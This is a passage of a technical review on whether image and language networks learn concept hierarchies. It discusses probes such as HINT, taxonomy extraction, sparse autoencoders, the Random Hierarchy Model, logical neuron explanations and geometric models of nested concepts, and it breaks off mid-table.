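
A network learns broad distinctions before finer ones only if it has more than one layer of weights. With a single layer, every distinction reaches the same fraction of its final strength at the same time.

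The theory matches the order that Alsallakh and colleagues observed, but it doesn't transfer directly to image classifiers. The network in the example is trained to output that canaries and salmon both move, whereas ImageNet's labels don't include properties that classes share. If the outputs were only the four names and the inputs were still uncorrelated, all the singular values would be equal and the network would learn no distinction before the others. In an image classifier, the broad groups must therefore come from similarities between the photographs, which this solution leaves out by assuming uncorrelated inputs.

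### A probe for "mammal"

Wang and colleagues designed HINT to look for WordNet's general categories in a trained network. It works in three steps.

1. Find the positions in a layer that matter. For a photograph labelled "husky", calculate how strongly the husky score depends on the activations at each position, averaging over several noisy copies of the photograph. Positions that reach at least half of the maximum on the rescaled map count as examples of "husky" and of every category above it, such as "dog", "mammal" and "animal".
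2. Train a linear probe $L_e$ for each category $e$, which separates its positions from those of other categories and from the background.
3. Score each unit $d$ by how much it changes the probe's confidence when added to random sets of other units. This is a Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team.

For $M$ random sets $S_i$, and the collection $R$ of all positions, the score in step 3 is

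$$\phi_{d,e} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L_e^{S_i\cup\{d\}}(r)-L_e^{S_i}(r)\Big)\right| ,$$

where the superscript lists the units that keep their real values while the method randomises the rest. If adding a unit raises the probe's confidence at one position from 0.5 to 0.8, it contributes 0.3 there. Because of the absolute value, lowering the confidence from 0.5 to 0.2 also counts as 0.3.

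In VGG-19, the F1 score of the "mammal" probe rose from 0.04 in the fifth of 16 convolutional layers to about 0.8 in the fourteenth. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and misses, and is 1 for a perfect probe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network can't yet recognise mammals in the fifth layer.

HINT's low score for "mammal" and the finding that early layers separate broad groups well can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. HINT's probe uses the features at one position at a time, and in the fifth layer a position covers a patch only 24 pixels across, much smaller than most mammals in the photographs. The other study's classifiers used a layer's features for the whole photograph, so they could combine clues such as fur in one place and grass in another. "Natural or artificial" is also a broader distinction than "mammal". HINT's score shows that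 a small patch doesn't identify a mammal, but the layer as a whole may still carry the information.

### Unit 445

In VGG-19's fourteenth convolutional layer, unit 445 had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the unit captures both general and specific features that nobody labelled.

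The unit may detect only dogs' faces. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and dogs belong to all five categories, so such a unit would help all five probes. Showing that it responds to mammals in general would require testing it on mammals that don't look like dogs.

The absolute value in the score makes this harder to interpret. Unit 199 scores highly for both "bird" and "car", and Wang and colleagues say it can detect both. But they also report that it becomes active on birds' heads and inactive on car wheels, so it could score highly for "car" because its inactivity helps identify one. The "bird" probe responds to car wheels as well as birds, so its output isn't a clean measure of the category either.

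### Locating birds with a probe for animals

To check the unit scores, Wang and colleagues built "animal" probes from the best-scoring units and used them to locate birds in CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. An answer counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes had an intersection over union above 0.5. They compared the chosen units with random ones:

| Units in the probe | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
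|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 10% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| Random 10% | 56.2% | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Best-scoring 80% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| Random 80% | 61.5% | 76.5% | 53.0% |

In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, the scores clearly picked out useful units. In VGG-16, a random tenth of the units did nearly as well, so a high score there is weaker evidence that a particular unit is useful.

The test doesn't show that the probes represent "animal", though, because every photograph in the collection contains a bird. A probe that detected only birds, or whatever stood out from the background, could pass. In a more specific test, the "mammal" probe covered 76.4% of the important region in photographs of mammals, but only 8.8% in photographs of people and 3.6% in photographs of plants. People are biologically mammals, but the hierarchy in HINT lists "person" separately from "animal", and the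 probe had learned the category as the researchers defined it.

### Building a tree from a trained network

A probe can only test for categories that someone has chosen in advance. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, instead construct a whole tree and then compare it with WordNet:

1. Record the activations of all the units, including the class outputs, on test photographs.
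2. Link any two units whose activations have a correlation above 0.3.
3. Turn each unit's place in this graph into a vector, so that units with similar links get similar vectors.
4. Repeatedly merge the closest vectors or clusters until only one cluster is left. The merges form a tree.
5. Match WordNet categories to the clusters that fit them best, and remove clusters without a match.

They score the tree by F1, once for immediate parents ("direct") and once for all ancestors ("transitive"). The table gives the best ImageNet results with one of the two methods they tried for step 3. The last network is a ResNet-152 with added branches like those in the modified AlexNet.

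| Network | Transitive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 trained with the hierarchy | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The column labels may be swapped, since an untrained network should find almost no immediate parents, while any tree with a very general category at the top gets some distant ancestors right by chance. Either way, the trained networks did much better than the untrained one, so training produces a structure that partly matches WordNet, though far from completely. The figures somewhat overstate the match, because Horta and colleagues report each network's results under the clustering settings that agreed best with WordNet.

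Other researchers have built trees from the final layer alone. *NBDT* (2020) clusters classes within a trained network and names each cluster after a WordNet category that all its members share, so a cluster of "dog" and "cat" could become "mammal". Any two objects share some category at a high enough level of WordNet, so a cluster can get a plausible name even if the network grouped its members for an unrelated reason.

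The tree can also depend on the network. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) compared trees from a ResNet10 and a WideResNet28 trained on the same ten classes. The WideResNet28's tree placed birds and frogs closer to where WordNet places them.

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, cluster CLIP models' activations for class names, rather than for photographs, into trees. To test a tree, they classify photographs by starting at the top and moving to the closest branch at each step. On ten classes, this gave the right answer for 92% of photographs with a large transformer and 46% with a ResNet-50. A model that is worse at matching photographs to names would score lower with any tree, so the gap doesn't only measure the quality of the trees. CLIP's training captions can contain words such as "dog" and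 "animal", so these trees can't show that general categories arise without labels.

Links in those trees also don't always mean "is a kind of". Keser and colleagues search for each cluster's name among concepts linked to its members by "is a", "part of", "has property" or "made of". They include the last three relations because the network may group classes by something other than kind, such as an indoor background.

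### Sharks, whales and woodwind instruments

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for categories in DINOv2, which was trained without labels. They trained a separate SAE with 12,288 features on each of its 40 layers. These were standard SAEs, not ones designed to find hierarchies.

For each feature $k$, they listed the ImageNet classes $C_k$ that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category $h_k$ that contains them all. They then calculated the coverage,

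$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|} ,$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of ImageNet classes in that category. A feature in layer 24 that was active for seven kinds of bird had a coverage of 0.119, because ImageNet has about 59 kinds. A feature that was active for every bird class and nothing else would have a coverage of 1. So would a feature for a single class, which is why the researchers also measured how far above its classes the category lies.

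In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. Their categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues say in their discussion that early layers match the hierarchy better, but in their results, later layers match it better.

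The 90 features that match WordNet categories are stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the SAE received no category names and neither it nor DINOv2 was trained to match WordNet. But these features make up less than 1% of the dictionary, and the examples are narrow categories that contain few classes. A feature for "animal" would have to respond to hundreds of classes to reach full coverage, and responding to a single artefact would lower its score sharply.

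The study provides little evidence about the early layers. It used only DINOv2's class token, a vector that gathers information about the whole image, and the researchers found almost nothing useful in it at those layers. Categories could already be present in the vectors for individual image patches.

### Do they look alike, or are they alike?

Things of the same kind usually look alike, so a network that grouped classes only by appearance would reproduce much of WordNet's hierarchy. Cases where appearance and kind don't match are more informative, and in most of them networks group classes by appearance.

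Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit in GoogLeNet that responded clearly more to "devices" than to everything else. WordNet groups devices together because people made them for some purpose, but they have no common shape. The features the researchers did find for whole groups often depended on shape, pose and background. Features for fish depended on the background, and some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded to mammals because of a shared pose.

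A network can also rely heavily on colour to group categories. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted photographs to greyscale, group-level precision, the share of photographs assigned to a group that belonged there, fell by 60 percentage points for fruit and 43 for vegetables. The network confused fruit and vegetables with other groups, such as tableware.

Wang and colleagues found similar evidence that much of what a "bird" probe detects may be pointed shapes, such as beaks. They altered 300 photographs of other things so that VGG-19 classified them as birds, then used the probe to find the regions responsible. Most of these regions contained something pointed. In a picture of a coffee mug, for instance, the probe highlighted the only pointed shape. A new probe trained only on the highlighted regions located real birds correctly in 64.3% of photographs, compared with 70.1% for the original.

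Backgrounds are another problem, as in the background-based ResNet tree that Lee and colleagues compare with WordNet. Whales, sharks and warships all tend to appear against water, so part of what the DINOv2 features have in common might be the sea. Whales and warships have separate features, so water isn't the whole explanation, but measuring how much it contributes would require photographs with changed backgrounds.

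A network that receives only photographs has no information about ancestry or purpose, but a category based on appearance would still count as one. "Things that look like dogs" would be a sensible version of "dog". Such a category would fail where WordNet groups things by properties that can't be seen, so a WordNet name can overstate what the network has learned.

### A category that nobody uses

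A successful probe for "mammal" doesn't even show that the network groups mammals by appearance. Suppose a late layer has one unit for each class, and each unit responds only to its own class. A probe that gives every mammal unit a weight of 1 and every other unit a weight of 0 will recognise every mammal. A probe could recognise an arbitrary category of huskies, teapots and roses just as easily. Such probes work better when a layer separates the individual classes better, so the rise in HINT's F1 score could partly reflect improved class separation.

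Two controls would help show whether a network has learned the category "mammal". The first is to train probes on random groups with as many classes as "mammal". If these did as well, the "mammal" probe's success would be little evidence that the network had learned the category. The second is to leave some mammals, such as cats, out of the probe's training. A probe that had found something common to mammals should still work on cats, whereas one that had merely added up individual breeds would fail.

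Neither control shows whether the network uses the category. HINT is especially weak on this point because its first step selects positions by their effect on the husky score, and no step tests whether the network needs "mammal" to produce that score. Olson and colleagues leave causal interventions to future research.

Researchers could train a "mammal" probe without cats, subtract the direction it finds from the activations of a late layer, and measure how the class scores change. If the network uses a general category, the scores of all mammal classes should fall, including those of cats, and a photograph of a husky might be classified as a lizard or a teapot. If the network only compares individual breeds, removing the direction should mostly affect the breeds in the probe's training set. Researchers could also test the reverse by adding the direction to the activations for a photograph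 of a lizard, which should shift the network's output towards mammals.

Even a clear result would need checking against related concepts. Lee and colleagues warn that changing one concept in a network can affect others, as replacing "round" would affect "wheel" and "car". Subtracting "mammal" could likewise remove "fur", and the network might then fail on huskies because it no longer detects fur, even if it never used the category. Removing a separate "fur" direction and comparing the results would help show whether the network relied on the category or on fur, particularly for mammals with little visible fur, such as whales and elephants.

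## How can a concept hierarchy be modelled?

Researchers can test whether a network has learned a hierarchy only if they have defined that hierarchy. A diagram with "animal" above "dog" doesn't specify, for example, whether "dog" can have a second parent, or how much of a dog must be visible before the network should recognise one. Several mathematical models make such choices explicit, some suited to hierarchies of parts and others to hierarchies of kinds.

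### Trees, shared parents and redundant links

The simplest model is a graph, in which concepts are nodes and links connect each concept to its parents. In a tree, every concept has exactly one parent, except the root at the top, which has none.

A tree allows each concept only one parent, which is too strict for both part and kind relations. Cars, trucks and bicycles all have wheels, so a tree of parts would need three separate wheel concepts. Kinds overlap too, and WordNet lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". A directed acyclic graph (DAG) allows a concept to have several parents, as long as the links never form a cycle, which would put a concept above itself.

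A DAG can contain redundant links. If "husky" links to "dog" and "dog" links to "animal", a direct link from "husky" to "animal" adds no information. Transitive reduction removes all such links while preserving which concepts are above which, and it has exactly one result for any DAG. This is useful for hierarchies that researchers infer from activations, because a co-activation rule like the one in *CFM* would, on its own, link "husky" to every category above it. For a chain of five concepts, such a rule would produce ten links where four are enough.

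Removing redundant links is safe if the links mean "is a kind of", but not if they mean "is computed from". In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, for example, some connections bypass the left-facing and right-facing pathways. These direct connections have their own weights, so a diagram without them would leave out part of the computation.

### Recognising a concept from some of its parts

Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn start with a simple tree and add a rule for when a network should recognise a concept, which a graph alone doesn't specify. Concepts at level 0 are the most basic. Every concept at a higher level has exactly $k$ children on the level below, and no two concepts share a child.

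Let $B$ be the set of level-0 concepts present in the input, and let $r$ be the share of children that a concept needs. The rule works upwards from the bottom. If $C_\ell$ is the set of all concepts at level $\ell$, the supported ones are

$$B_0 = B \cap C_0, \qquad B_\ell = \{c \in C_\ell : |\text{children}(c) \cap B_{\ell-1}| \ge rk\} .$$

There are two thresholds, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The network must recognise a concept that has support at the higher threshold $r_2$, and must not recognise one that lacks support at the lower threshold $r_1$. If a concept has support at $r_1$ but not at $r_2$, either outcome is acceptable.

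Suppose $k = 4$, $r_1 = 0.6$ and $r_2 = 0.75$. Then three recognised children are enough and two are too few, so there are no borderline cases. A level-2 concept has four children and 16 leaves, which are the level-0 concepts below it. For a person, the children might be head, torso, arms and legs, with four details each.

| Leaves present under each child | Total | Children recognised | Person recognised? |
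|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 | No |

Nine well-placed leaves are enough, but twelve badly placed ones aren't. A rule that only counts leaves can't get both cases right, because twelve leaves meet any minimum that nine meet.

Giving some leaves more weight than others doesn't help. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn prove this by supposing that the neuron for the top concept receives input directly from the leaves, with weights that add up to $W$. In this example, the proof works as follows:

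- Take the three children whose leaves have the smallest total weight, and the three lightest leaves of each. These nine leaves carry at most $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{9}{16}$ of $W$. The neuron has to fire for them, so its threshold can't be higher than $\tfrac{9}{16}W$.
- Take all the leaves of the two heaviest children, and the two heaviest leaves of each of the others. These twelve leaves carry at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{12}{16}$ of $W$. The neuron must not fire for them, so its threshold has to be higher than $\tfrac{12}{16}W$.

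No threshold meets both requirements, so a network needs at least two layers above its input to recognise a two-level concept in this tolerant way. The example meets the theorem's two conditions. The first is that $r_1k$, here 2.4, isn't a whole number. The second is that $(r_2')^2 \le 2r_1' - (r_1')^2$, where $r_2'$ is $r_2$ rounded up to a whole number of children and $r_1'$ is $r_1$ rounded down. Here $r_2' = \tfrac34$ and $r_1' = \tfrac12$, which gives $\tfrac{9}{16} \le \tfrac34$. For deeper hierarchies, Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn have only a preliminary result, which relies on an assumption they consider too strong.

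The network needs depth because it must recognise a concept even when some parts are missing. If a concept required every child at every level, it would require all 16 leaves, and a single neuron could check for that. If any one child were enough at every level, any one leaf would be enough, and a single neuron could check for that too. Both cases violate the second condition. The first is a strict AND over parts. The second is an OR over kinds, so the bound doesn't apply to a pure kind hierarchy. For example, a network with detectors for every type of car, truck and bus can compute "vehicle" from them in one step.

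### Teaching the parts before the whole

Two layers are also sufficient for this example. The network needs one neuron per concept, a weight of 1 from each child, a weight of 0 from everything else, and a threshold of $(r_1+r_2)k/2 = 2.7$. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn show that a network can learn equivalent weights. They use a simplified spiking network, a model inspired by the brain in which each neuron either fires or doesn't at each time step. When a neuron learns, it changes its weights $w$ by Oja's rule,

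$$w \leftarrow w + \eta z\,(x - zw) ,$$

where $x$ records which inputs fired, $z$ is their weighted sum and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If an input didn't fire, its weight shrinks. If it did, its weight moves towards the value at which $zw = 1$. With $k$ active inputs of equal weight, $z = kw$, so the weights settle at $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the example this is 0.5, and the threshold for the learned network is 1.35. Three children add up to 1.5 and two to only 1, so the neuron makes the right decision.

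The teacher shows a concept by making all its leaves fire, and has to show each child often enough before showing the parent. The closer the two thresholds are, the more often the teacher has to show each concept. With the example's values, one term of the theorem's formula alone comes to 108 showings per concept. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn also prove a version in which the teacher shows only a random share of the children each time. That version needs more showings, but their number also has an upper limit, because a long run that happens to leave out one child could make the neuron forget that child.

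These theorems are weak evidence about image networks. The proof assumes a separate mechanism that picks one neuron to learn, in the layer whose number matches the concept's level, so it assumes the match between level and layer instead of deriving it. It also assumes that the network learns lower-level concepts first, whereas an ImageNet network isn't trained on heads before it is trained on people. The model also ignores the positions of parts, so a person with arms and legs swapped would still count as a person.

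Two later papers relax the assumption of one neuron per concept. *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks* (Lynch, 2025) gives each concept several neurons, so that the network can still recognise it if a few fail. *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations* (Lynch, 2025) proves that networks with one neuron per concept are valid abstractions of these larger ones. This redundancy differs from superposition, in which one neuron serves several concepts. Both papers still assume that no two concepts share a child, though Lynch mentions other work that allows a small amount of overlap.

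### Learning a hierarchy from labels alone

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study networks that receive only inputs and class labels, as image classifiers do. They use artificial data with a known hierarchy, which they call the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates an example like this:

1. Pick a class label.
2. Replace the label with a sequence of $s$ high-level features, chosen at random from the $m$ sequences that the rules allow for that label.
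3. Replace each of those features with a sequence of $s$ lower-level features, again chosen from $m$ options.
4. Continue for $L$ levels. The result is a string of $d = s^L$ basic features, which is the network's input.

The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. Sequences that can replace the same feature are synonyms. No sequence can replace more than one feature, so the string always determines the label.

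This model combines AND and OR. A feature is present if one of its $m$ sequences is present (OR), and a sequence is present if all its parts are present in the right order (AND). Unlike in the trees above, the same low-level feature can appear in the sequences of several higher-level ones. Position also matters, since swapping two parts gives a different sequence.

One of their settings has eight classes, with $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$. Inputs are eight features long, and there are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible examples. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

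$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

training examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. For this setting, that comes to $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$. Networks with only two layers needed a number proportional to all the possible examples, which grows exponentially with the length of the input. The researchers tested these shallow networks only on hierarchies with two levels. They also used an easier pass mark for them: an error below 70% of that from guessing, compared with 10% for the deep networks. The difference is therefore larger than the counts alone suggest.

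### Why a few thousand examples are enough

A network can identify synonyms by their relation to the labels. If two sequences are synonyms, they appear equally often with each class, whereas sequences with different meanings usually don't. With few examples, chance variation hides these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the real differences and of the chance variation after $P$ examples. If $v$ is the number of features at each level, the two are

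$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2} .$$

They are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which is the number of examples that the deep networks needed.

To see whether the networks treat synonyms alike, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. They divided this by the change from replacing the whole input, so 0 means the swap had no effect on the layer. With enough training examples, the second layer became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third layer to swaps one level up, and so on. This is much more direct evidence of a learned hierarchy than exists for photographs, but the test was only possible because the researchers had written the hierarchy themselves.

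Depth alone wasn't enough. Deep networks failed when trained in a "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layers don't learn new features. They also failed on a version of the data in which no part was more common in one class than in another, even after training on more than 90% of all possible examples. A network apparently learns parts from labels only if individual parts give some clue to the label, as wheels do for cars.

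Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from about $m^L$ examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. They train one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns how probable each label is given a single group of features. Synonyms get the same probabilities, so the next layer can treat them as one symbol, even though the layer before it can't recover the true rules. The proof assumes that the network's layers match the levels of the hierarchy and that its designers know $s$. It doesn't show that shallow networks must fail, a claim that still rests on experiments and approximate arguments.

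It is unclear how much this explains about photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, should require between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the estimate is sensitive to the number of levels and synonyms, both of which they had to guess. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) acknowledges that the tree behind natural data may vary in shape between examples, and that context can have effects that no tree describes. For instance, a hedge may hide half of a car in a photograph.

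The fixed groups also favour convolutional networks. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) finds that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on this kind of data, because applying the same filter everywhere gives them access to stronger correlations. This advantage may not hold for photographs, whose parts don't come in neat groups of equal size.

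### Describing a unit with a formula

A different approach starts with a trained network and looks for a logical formula that describes what one of its units detects. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extend Network Dissection in this way. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 labelled concepts. They score a formula as Network Dissection scores a single concept, by how well the pixels that fit it overlap with the unit's mask. The search has three steps:

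1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with further concepts, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat up to a maximum length.

For unit 483, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. The gain was larger for unit 106, which Network Dissection labels a bullring detector with a score of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, including pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluding football fields, scored 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports fields in general.

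Across all units, the mean score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten. But a rise was bound to happen, because the search tries thousands of extensions at every step and keeps only those that score well. Adding a concept can raise the score even if most of the pixels it adds fall outside the mask. Suppose a formula and a mask share 2,000 pixels, and their union is 12,000, for a score of 0.167. If castles cover 100 further pixels inside the mask and 200 outside the union, adding "OR castle" raises the score to $2{,}100 / 12{,}200 = 0.172$, although two thirds of the added pixels are outside the mask. The added pixels could all come from one photograph of a castle that happens to have a lawn.

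Scoring each formula on photographs not used in the search would show how much of the gain is accidental. Searching for formulas that match scrambled masks would give a baseline for chance.

Mu and Andreas have some evidence that the formulas describe something real. The network was more accurate on images where units with high-scoring formulas were active, and this correlation grew stronger with longer formulas, though it was still modest at length ten (0.31). They also used the formulas to choose image patches that would change the network's answer when pasted into a photograph. This is better evidence, because a formula that matched a unit's activity only by coincidence would be a poor guide to which patches work.

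They inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand, and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. One meaningful combination was "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", which fits an obvious general category. Another was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", whose members have little in common except vertical rails, a feature the dataset doesn't label. For a third unit, the best short formula was "operating room OR castle OR bathroom", which probably doesn't correspond to any category. An OR formula can therefore suggest a general category, but a person still has to decide whether its members belong together.

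The formulas can't describe how parts make up a whole. AND applies to each pixel separately, and hardly any pixel shows both a wheel and a window, so "wheel AND window" matches almost nothing. "Wheel AND car" matches the pixels on a car's wheels, which have both labels, but it describes a kind of wheel and not a car. Mu and Andreas leave spatial relations such as "above" and "below" to future work.

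### Regions inside regions

Geometric models represent concepts as regions or directions in a space. Nested regions are a natural way to model a hierarchy of kinds. If the region for "husky" lies inside the region for "dog", which lies inside the region for "animal", every point that counts as a husky also counts as a dog and an animal. Regions can also overlap, so "dog" can lie within both "canine" and "domestic animal".

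Linear probes can't represent a concept hierarchy exactly. A probe has a flat boundary and assigns everything on one side of it to its concept. One such half of the space fits inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. If "dog" and "cat" were both inside "animal", all three boundaries would have to be parallel, and then one of "dog" and "cat" would contain the other. Probes can still be nested approximately, because the nesting only has to hold for activations that actually occur. Lee and colleagues count only a few methods that represent concepts as regions or more general subspaces instead of vectors.

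A concept hierarchy can be modelled with boxes, which have an upper and a lower limit on every coordinate, or with cones, which start at a point and widen outwards. In the simplest version of cones, a concept lies in another's cone if each of its coordinates is at least as large as the other's. For example, if "animal" is at (1, 1), "dog" at (2, 3), "husky" at (3, 5) and "cat" at (4, 1), then the dog, the husky and the cat are all in the animal's cone, and the husky is also in the dog's. The dog and the cat are not in each other's cones, because the dog has the larger second coordinate and the cat has the larger first one.

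Neither model suits the relation between a part and its whole. If the region for "wheel" were inside the region for "car", every picture of a wheel would count as a picture of a car.

Large trees also need a lot of space. If every concept has three children, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ concepts ten levels below the root. Suppose each level is one unit further from the centre of a flat plane. The circle at distance 10 has a circumference of $2\pi \times 10 \approx 63$, so neighbouring concepts would be about 0.001 units apart. In a hyperbolic plane, which is curved so that circles grow much faster with radius, the circumference at distance $r$ is $2\pi \sinh r$. At distance 10 it is about 69,000, which leaves more than one unit per concept.

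Researchers have used this property since at least 2017. *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025), which represents hierarchies in spacetime, cites Poincaré embeddings from 2017 and a 2018 successor that uses different coordinates for hyperbolic space. Some classifiers with a layer of named concepts also use hyperbolic space. But its advantage over flat space is largest in two or three dimensions. Layers of image networks often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and even a flat space with that many dimensions has room for large trees. Distance in hyperbolic space also doesn't specify what a link means, so a tree of parts would fit as well as a tree of kinds.

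### From "animal" to "mammal" at a right angle

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) look for hierarchies of kinds in the directions of a language model's activation space. The model has an output vector for each word or word fragment it can produce. Park and colleagues argue that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's activations should make animal words more likely without changing which animal is most likely. Moving from "mammal" to "bird" should change which kind of animal is likely, but not how likely the word is to name an animal.

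These requirements lead to right angles. If $\ell_w$ is the vector for a concept and $\ell_z$ the vector for one of its kinds, Park and colleagues derive that

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0 .$$

For example, if "animal" is $(2, 0)$ and "mammal" is $(2, 1)$, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is $(0, 1)$, which is at a right angle to "animal". The first coordinate, which measures being an animal, stays at 2. Each further step down the hierarchy is at a right angle to the one before. The four categories mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a tetrahedron.

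Angles in a language model's original vector space aren't well defined, because stretching the output vectors and shrinking the activations to match would change the angles but not the model's predictions. Park and colleagues therefore transform the space before measuring angles. They tested the theory on 957 WordNet concepts in Google's language model Gemma, and the 2025 version of the paper adds LLaMA-3. They report that the results confirm the theory.

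Whether the right angles reflect meaning is disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same patterns appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. To see how this can happen, suppose four words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. A concept that covers all four words is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, and one that covers the first two is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0)$. The step from the first concept to the second is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$. Its dot product with the first concept's vector is zero, so the two are at right angles. The result is the same for any four words, even unrelated ones such as "husky", "teapot", "Tuesday" and "seven".

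Real word vectors aren't exactly at right angles, and averaging is a simplification. But *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts tend to have nearly orthogonal vectors in these models, so the example is plausible. To show that the right angles come from meaning, researchers would have to compare real categories with random groups of words that contain random subgroups.

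*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead explains the hierarchy by how often words appear near one another in text. It predicts from these frequencies that the directions along which word vectors vary most will separate broad categories, and that directions with less variation will separate narrower ones. The prediction held for word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, and extended to large language models. On this account, the hierarchy in the geometry is real but needn't involve exact right angles. The order from broad to narrow matches the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which broad distinctions had the largest singular values.

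Park and colleagues' method also works only with the output vectors and with concepts that are a single token, the unit of text a model processes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can't handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of "baseball player" and proposes a linear method that works with such names and with intermediate layers.

None of these geometric results come from image classifiers. But an ImageNet network has one weight vector per class in its last layer, so researchers could run a similar test on "husky", "dog" and "animal", using random groups of classes as the control.

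### Matching the model to the relation

The models differ mainly in what has to be true for a higher concept to apply.

| Model | The higher concept applies if | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with thresholds | Enough of its children are recognised | Parts |
| Random Hierarchy Model | One of its ordered sequences is complete | Parts that come in several versions |
| Logical formula | A pixel's labels satisfy the formula | Kinds and attributes |
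| Nested regions or cones | The point lies inside the region | Kinds |
| Orthogonal directions | The vector keeps the concept's component | Kinds |

Some inferences combine kind and part relations. Huskies are dogs and dogs have tails, so a husky should have a tail. A graph can support this inference if its links have labels, such as the "IsSubclassOf" and "IsPartOf" that Lee and colleagues take from research on knowledge representation. "Husky" inherits the tail from "dog", but "animal" doesn't, since many animals have no tail. The labelled graph doesn't specify how a network represents these relations. To test the graph against a network's activations, researchers would need a containment test for the kind links and a threshold that tolerates missing parts for the part links, since a picture of a husky may not show its tail.

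## Can sparse autoencoders find a concept hierarchy?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without category names, so if some of its features are more general than others, nobody specified that order by hand.

Researchers usually train an SAE on a single layer, so "tennis" and "tennis racket" are two features of the same activations. A link between them means that one is more general, not that the network computed one from the other. SAE hierarchies are therefore closer to hierarchies of kinds than to circuits, although they also include looser relations (a tennis racket is not a kind of tennis).

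### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

An SAE's encoder computes the feature activations $z$ from an activation vector $a$, and its decoder uses them as weights on the dictionary directions $d_i$ to approximate $a$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Each row of $W$ determines which activations its feature responds to, while $b$ and $c$ are constants. The function $\sigma$ sets most feature activations to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the $k$ largest. In a typical image experiment, $a$ has 768 numbers, the dictionary has 6,144 features, and up to 64 of them can be active for any one image.

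Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2$ small. Some SAEs have no fixed limit on active features and instead add a penalty for their total activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

Neither version refers to any relation between features. Both favour descriptions that use few features, and this works against a hierarchy.

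### How "tennis racket" replaces "tennis"

Suppose a photograph of an empty tennis court has the activations (1, 0), and one that also shows a racket has (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both photographs perfectly:

| | Hierarchical dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of "tennis" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
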